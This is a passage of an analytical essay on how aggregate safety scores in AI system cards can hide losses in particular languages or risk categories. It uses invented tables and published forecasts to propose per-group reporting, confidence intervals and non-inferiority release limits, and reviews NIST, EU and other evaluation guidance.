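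Averaging these groups wouldn't make much sense anyway. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic explains that it grades long conversations by separate criteria for each risk area and that readers shouldn't compare scores between areas. A five-point gain on weapons and a five-point loss on surveillance would cancel in the average, even though the points aren't equivalent.

In the Claude Fable 5 card, Anthropic similarly reports that Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 generally performed like earlier models, with some regressions in how they responded to users talking about suicide and self-harm. Changes to the claude.ai system prompt largely addressed these regressions, so the average claude.ai user might never notice them, but developers on the API don't get that prompt automatically.

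A reader can sometimes work out the category weights from a few numbers in a summary. *Section 8*, an outside summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the model's harmless response rate as 97.84%, compared with 99.27% for Opus 4.6. It attributes nearly all of that gap to a newly added category, illegal and controlled substances, where Mythos Preview failed more than 25% of the time and Opus 4.6 less than 5%. Because the models differ by more than 20 percentage points in this category but it moves the total by only 1.43, its weight must be about 7% or less. That would fit a test with roughly 15 equally weighted categories. The two models must also have done about equally well on the other categories combined.

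The new category also changed what the headline score measures. Opus 4.6 had scored 99.64% in its own card, before the category was added. If Anthropic had left drugs out of the test, the new model's worst result would not have appeared anywhere in the published scores. Readers can't calculate a loss in an untested group from published numbers, so it is worth comparing the categories with the ways people use the product.

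### Separate results for teenagers

In the September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published separate test results for users under 18 in six categories: sexual content, emotional reliance, self-harm, eating disorders, gore, and a combined category for age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six, with the largest gains on eating disorders and the combined category.

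This is good practice for two reasons. A gain among adults, who presumably make up most of the traffic, can't hide a decline among teenagers. And because every category improved, a reader can rule out an offset between categories without knowing their weights. Offsets within a category, such as between languages, are still possible.

The scores don't show whether ChatGPT is safer for teenagers than for adults, because OpenAI holds its models to stricter rules with teenagers. OpenAI also ran the tests with its under-18 protections switched on, so the results don't cover a 15-year-old whom the system mistakes for an adult and therefore treats differently.

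In the same card, OpenAI reports that Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on requests that combine text and images, but worse on hateful content, though that difference wasn't statistically significant. Because OpenAI named the category, readers can watch for it in the next card.

### Recalculating the GPT-5.6 forecast

OpenAI made its forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol by replaying past conversations. The forecast includes enough numbers to check the claim that violations would stay about the same on average.

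| Forecast per 100,000 turns | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Change | Relative change, as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disallowed sexual content | 50 | 70 | +20 | +40% |
| Disallowed mental health replies | 30 | 20 | −10 | about −40% |

The relative changes cancel, but the absolute changes together add between about 5 and 11 violations per 100,000 turns, allowing for rounding. In the second row, a fall from 30 to 20 is a third, which doesn't match the listed percentage, but OpenAI rounded the rates to hundredths of a percent. A fall from 34 to 20, for example, would fit both the rounded rates and the percentage.

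Whether that contradicts "about the same" depends on what OpenAI averaged. If it averaged the percentage changes, each category has equal weight, and a 40% rise in a common violation cancels a 40% fall in a rare one. If it added up the violations, small declines in other categories must have offset most of the remaining increase.

Both changes were significant at the 0.1 level in OpenAI's test, which did not correct for multiple comparisons. With ten independent categories and no real changes, that test would flag two or more categories about a quarter of the time, so two flagged categories are weak evidence of real changes unless their p-values were far below 0.1.

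Whether a rise in violations is statistically significant depends on the number of conversations. With 100,000 for each model, a rise from 50 violations to 70 has a p-value of about 0.08, which is significant at 0.1 but not at 0.01, the threshold after a Bonferroni correction for ten categories. With 300,000 for each model, the same rates have a p-value of about 0.002, which is well below both thresholds.

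The test can also miss real changes in rare categories. The forecast for harassment was 8.6 violations per 100,000 turns. If the rate for GPT-5.5 had been 6.1, that would also be a 40% rise, but the test would probably not flag it even with 300,000 conversations for each model. So the categories that OpenAI left unflagged may still have changed.

Errors in the simulation are a separate problem. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5, the simulated rates were off by a median factor of 1.2. The larger errors were mostly in rare categories and mostly consistent with chance. For the forecast, OpenAI compared one simulation with another, which should cancel some of this error if it affects both models alike.

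OpenAI couldn't check how its earlier forecast for GPT-5.5 turned out because it had since changed the simulation too much for a fair comparison. It says it will prioritize such checks for future cards.

The forecast also covers Sol but not Terra and Luna, the two cheaper models released with it, and it leaves out conversations with images or other media. If sexual content rose mainly in conversations with images, or if Luna handled mental health worse than its predecessor, the forecast would not show it.

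## Writing a report that shows the offsets

A developer can spare readers this reconstruction by publishing numbers it mostly already has. The next two tables show a minimum report for case B of the invented example, where the headline score stayed at 94.9% although the model got worse in every language. Suppose the developer wrote 2,000 harmful prompts in each language and gave all 6,000 to both models. The ± figures are 95% intervals, calculated as if the traffic shares were exact.

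| Invented data, case B | Prompts | Old share | New share | Old rate | New rate | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2,000 | 70% | 80% | 97.0% ± 0.7 | 96.6% ± 0.8 | −0.4 ± 0.7 |
| Hindi | 2,000 | 20% | 14% | 92.0% ± 1.2 | 90.5% ± 1.3 | −1.5 ± 1.0 |
| Arabic | 2,000 | 10% | 6% | 86.0% ± 1.5 | 82.5% ± 1.7 | −3.5 ± 1.3 |

| Entry for the whole model | Case B |
|---|---|
| Group definitions | Language of the user's latest message; list dated before the new model's first test |
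| Headline score, each model's own traffic | Old 94.9% ± 0.6, new 94.9% ± 0.7 |
| Fixed-weight score, old shares | Old 94.9% ± 0.6, new 94.0% ± 0.6 |
| Within-group change (net), old shares | −0.93 ± 0.53 |
| Mix effect, new model's rates | +0.93 |
| Gross change, old shares | 0.93 (noise alone would give about 0.33) |
| Worst group change | Arabic, −3.5 ± 1.3 |
| Changes to prompts or grader | None; one grader version for both models |

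The intervals for the changes depend on how many prompts had different outcomes under the two models, so the developer should publish those counts too. In this test, 120 Arabic prompts went from a safe answer to an unsafe one and 50 went the other way. The counts were 70 and 40 in Hindi, and 28 and 20 in English.

### What each entry is for

A dated list of groups, including the rule for messages that mix languages, keeps the developer from redrawing them once the results are in.

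The number of prompts shows how much evidence each row has. It also shows that the test's mix of prompts differs from the traffic's, so the new model's plain average over these 6,000 prompts, 89.9%, doesn't describe what users got.

The old and new rates show both the gaps between languages and the changes. Each change needs its own interval because the models answered the same prompts. Combining the intervals of the two Arabic rates would give ±2.3 points instead of ±1.3.

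Readers need the shares to calculate the headline score from the rates. A company that wants to keep its traffic secret could publish the rates with a fixed-weight score based on public weights. Readers then couldn't check the mix effect, but they could still apply their own weights. For example, a business whose harmful requests are half English and half Arabic would see its rate fall from 91.5% to about 89.6%.

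The score on each model's own traffic estimates what users received, and the fixed-weight score isolates the change in the model. The second table shows which shares and rates were used to calculate the within-group change and the mix effect, because a different choice would give different figures.

Gross and net change are the same size here, so no language's gain hid another's loss. Both entries give little weight to Arabic, which accounts for only 0.35 of the 0.93 points, and the worst group change compensates for this. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) similarly asks evaluators of AI agents to report the worst outcomes and the severity of failures as well as the average.

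The last entry covers the test itself. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, advises evaluators to always use the same scoring criteria, rubrics and graders for the models they compare. That can become impossible if the grader is another company's model. The National Fair Housing Alliance, an American civil rights group, tested how language models recommend houses and found that the whole evaluation would break if the provider withdrew the grader. Its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) therefore asks for a written plan for replacing the grader. If the developer has kept the old model's answers, it can regrade them with the replacement grader.

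### The sentences beside the headline score

Many readers will see only the headline score, so the most important findings should stand next to it. For case B, two sentences are enough:

> The new model scores 94.9%, the same as the old one, but only because English requests grew from 70% to 80% of the total. With the old mix of languages, it would have scored 94.0%. Measured safety fell in all three languages. In Arabic it fell from 86.0% to 82.5%, more than the 2-point drop allowed for release.

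The summary says "measured" because the English interval includes zero, so the English drop could be chance.

The developer could instead have written that safety was "comparable to the previous model". That would be true of the headline score, but an Arabic speaker would reasonably take it to mean that the new model was about as safe for them as the old one, when it gives harmful help on Arabic requests a quarter more often. A company planning an Arabic customer service bot might expect the overall failure rate of 5.1% and get 17.5%. If the school launch that brought in the English requests ended and the old traffic returned, the headline score would fall by 0.93 points, and the developer's own staff might look for a fault in whatever they had changed that week.

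In case A, the traffic didn't change, so the summary would instead need to explain that the score stayed at 94.9% because a gain of 0.8 points in English offset losses of 1.3 points in Hindi and 3.0 points in Arabic.

### A release limit for each group

A developer that has adopted a rule against letting any group get worse needs to define "worse", since test scores always move a little. One way is to set a limit for each group in advance and to pass the group only if the whole interval for its change is better than the limit:

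change − 1.96 × standard error > −limit

Medical researchers use the same approach, called a non-inferiority test, to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an existing one. A group fails if its whole interval is worse than the limit, and the result is inconclusive if the interval includes the limit.

| Invented data, case B | Interval for the change | Result with a 2-point limit |
|---|---|---|
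| English | −1.1 to +0.3 | Passes |
| Hindi | −2.5 to −0.5 | Not established |
| Arabic | −4.8 to −2.2 | Fails |

Arabic's fall of 3.5 points is clearly too large, so the developer shouldn't release this model for Arabic. Hindi's measured fall of 1.5 points is within the limit, but the real fall could be as large as 2.5.

The result for a small group is easy to misread. Suppose the developer also tested 100 Swahili prompts, and three got worse while three got better. The measured change is zero, and a standard test would find no significant decline. But the interval runs from −4.8 to +4.8 points, so the true loss could be larger than the one measured in Arabic. A rule that blocked only statistically significant declines would pass Swahili, and developers could pass it more easily by testing fewer prompts.

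Using more prompts is the best remedy, but the number needed depends on how close the real change is to the limit. If 5.5% of outcomes differ between the models, as in the Hindi test, a language with no real change needs about 1,080 prompts for an 80% chance of passing. If Hindi has really fallen by 1.5 points, the same chance requires about 17,000. The developer should choose the number in advance, because adding prompts in batches and stopping at the first pass would give a bad model several chances to pass by luck.

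When good prompts are scarce, partial pooling can help. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) found that combining a group's own average with a regression prediction gave consistently more precise estimates than using either one alone. But with pooling, Swahili could pass largely because other languages did well, and the rule is meant to find out whether Swahili is an exception. A developer that wants to use pooling should say so before the test and also publish the unpooled result.

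If neither remedy is practical, the report should say "not established" and give the largest loss that the test can't rule out. The developer might still release the model, for instance because it fixes a serious fault elsewhere. In that case, the developer should say that it accepted the uncertainty and should check Swahili conversations after the release.

The same limit can have different consequences in different groups. A 2-point fall in Arabic raises failures from 14% to 16%, while the same fall in English raises them from 3% to 5%. On the old traffic, the English fall would add 1,400 harmful answers per 100,000 requests and the Arabic fall would add 200. A developer could reasonably set a limit of 1 point for English, which would make case B's English result "not established" as well.

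Small losses can also build up. If the rate for Arabic falls 1 point in each of five releases, every release could pass a large enough test, but it would still fall from 86% to 81% overall. Comparing each new model with a fixed earlier model, as well as with the one just before it, would catch this.

### Practical objections

The most obvious complaint is that nobody will read so many numbers. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026), in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, accept that long documents can overwhelm readers and take effort to maintain. They suggest separate versions for different audiences and a structure that lets people skip what they don't need. For a test with seven languages and 16 policy areas, the card could print 23 rows, one for each language and each policy area, and leave the 112 combinations to a data file.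 The text would mention any group that failed or wasn't established, even if its result appears only in the data file.

The limit rule can also produce false alarms. A group that has really lost 2 points or more has at most about a 2.5% chance of passing, but a group that hasn't changed can easily fail. If each of seven unchanged languages has an 80% chance of passing, all seven pass only 21% of the time. Raising the chance that all seven pass to 90% takes about 2,350 prompts per language instead of 1,080. Testing 112 combinations this way would take many more prompts, so it makes sense to apply release limits to a short list of groups and use the other groups' results to decide what to investigate.

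The privacy risk of reporting a subgroup depends on where its prompts come from. Prompts invented by staff don't expose any user, but a row based on six real conversations about self-harm at one school might. Leaving that row blank may not be enough. If the report gives 240 failures in total and 234 in the other rows, anyone can work out that the missing number is six. Merging the small group with a similar one, for both models, prevents this but could hide an offset inside the merged group. An outside auditor bound to secrecy could check the unmerged figures.

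The objection that detailed results could help attackers is harder to answer. Amironesei and Dunietz note that some information is useful to "both legitimate interested parties and malicious attackers". A would-be bomber could learn what to try from a table showing that a model fails most often on Arabic questions about explosives. Keeping the table secret offers limited protection, since anyone can translate a request into seven languages and see which version works. Secrecy also keeps the information from companies that could add their own safeguards. One compromise is to publish results by language and by broad category, and to put the combinations for the most dangerous subjects in a restricted annex for auditors and regulators. The developer should still state in the public report that the annex exists, how many groups in it failed, and when it expects to publish the details.

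Finally, a developer could choose groups that make its model look good. Dating the list of groups helps, but a developer that knows its model is weak in Arabic could leave Arabic off from the start. Keeping the same groups across releases makes an omission easier to notice, and outsiders can look for other omissions if they have the result for every prompt. Researchers rarely publish such results. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues reported their results in full. It recommends that researchers release every result, along with the test questions and labels, except where privacy or practical constraints prevent it.

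If a safety developer publishes its prompts, later models may learn them in training and score better than they would on new ones. The developer could instead release a file with one row per prompt, listing an anonymous number, the language, the policy area and both models' results. Anyone could then recalculate the changes and intervals or combine the labels in new ways, but without the text of the prompts they couldn't find a group that no label describes.

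An auditor with access to the prompts and answers could choose an extra set of groups and reveal it only after the developer has finished testing. Reading the answers also matters, because NFHA's manual checks found invented facts and broken prompt templates that its automated scoring had missed. The auditor could also supply the test. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, a new NIST program tests models on data that developers haven't seen, starting with models that handle both images and text.

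### What existing guidance asks for

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 and wanted each card to report performance for different groups of people and for combinations of groups. Today's system cards descend from that proposal, but many of their safety scores are pooled across groups.

Burnell and colleagues argue for reporting subgroup results in AI evaluation generally. In one of their examples, a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. They point out that its accuracy would soar on a test made up only of light-skinned faces, which is a mix effect. In their guidelines, they recommend "breakdowns across features of the problem space" and a clear explanation of how researchers combined the results. They also recommend naming the important features in advance and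 correcting for multiple comparisons. But they don't ask for traffic shares or a comparison with the previous version, so a report could follow all four guidelines and still not show what changed between two models.

In Europe, the main document is the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act, which is binding law. The code's third appendix requires evaluations to have internal validity (flaws in the test's method must not explain its results), external validity (the results must hold under real-world conditions) and reproducibility (others must be able to get the same results). These terms don't create a duty to publish results by group. A regulator could argue that a score based mostly on English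 tests lacks external validity for Arabic speakers, but that would be an interpretation of the code.

The code does more for outside checking. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarizes the relevant provisions, under which companies must give qualified external evaluators the test sets and past evaluation results, among other things. An evaluator with both could fill in most of the table for case B, but not the traffic shares. The duty covers systemic risks, so it wouldn't necessarily extend to everyday harms. A company is also exempt if it can't find a suitable evaluator after reasonable efforts, or if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says this comparison is based partly on comparable benchmark performance. If a company compared only headline scores, the new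 model in case B would qualify as similarly safe.

American guidance is voluntary and, so far, in draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft on testing language models in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The Princeton comment quotes the draft's advice to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". Readers could calculate group results from the item-level results only if each item had a group label. NFHA and 17 other organizations found too little in the draft about discrimination. For uses such as housing, lending and health care, they asked NIST to recommend "disaggregated performance reporting by protected class", meaning separate results by race, sex, disability and other characteristics that civil rights law covers.

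The documentation draft by Amironesei and Dunietz, published in July 2026, includes group results in its standard template for models. The template has a field for performance "on aggregate and disaggregated performance metrics", but this field is optional, as are confidence intervals. No evaluation field covers traffic shares or the change since the previous model. In another field, the template recommends disclosing limitations that testing has revealed and that "would not necessarily be obvious to potential model users". That field may be more useful for case B, because the headline score doesn't show the Arabic decline.

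International advice to evaluators has similar gaps. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells them to check whether what they are measuring has parts and, if so, to measure the parts separately or in a way that doesn't confuse them. However, its document mainly covers tests of what models can do, and leaves out refusal tests and the interpretation of results. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government's ISED, asks evaluators to state a test's purpose and the context of use it is meant to inform. A developer could meet that request by naming the languages and traffic behind its headline score, though the document doesn't explicitly ask for these details.

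Stricter rules could build on the documentation draft. It lets any interested party write a "profile", a version of the template for a particular use, and make optional fields required. A government that buys chatbots for a multilingual public could write a profile that requires every supplier to report old and new rates by language, with intervals and traffic shares.
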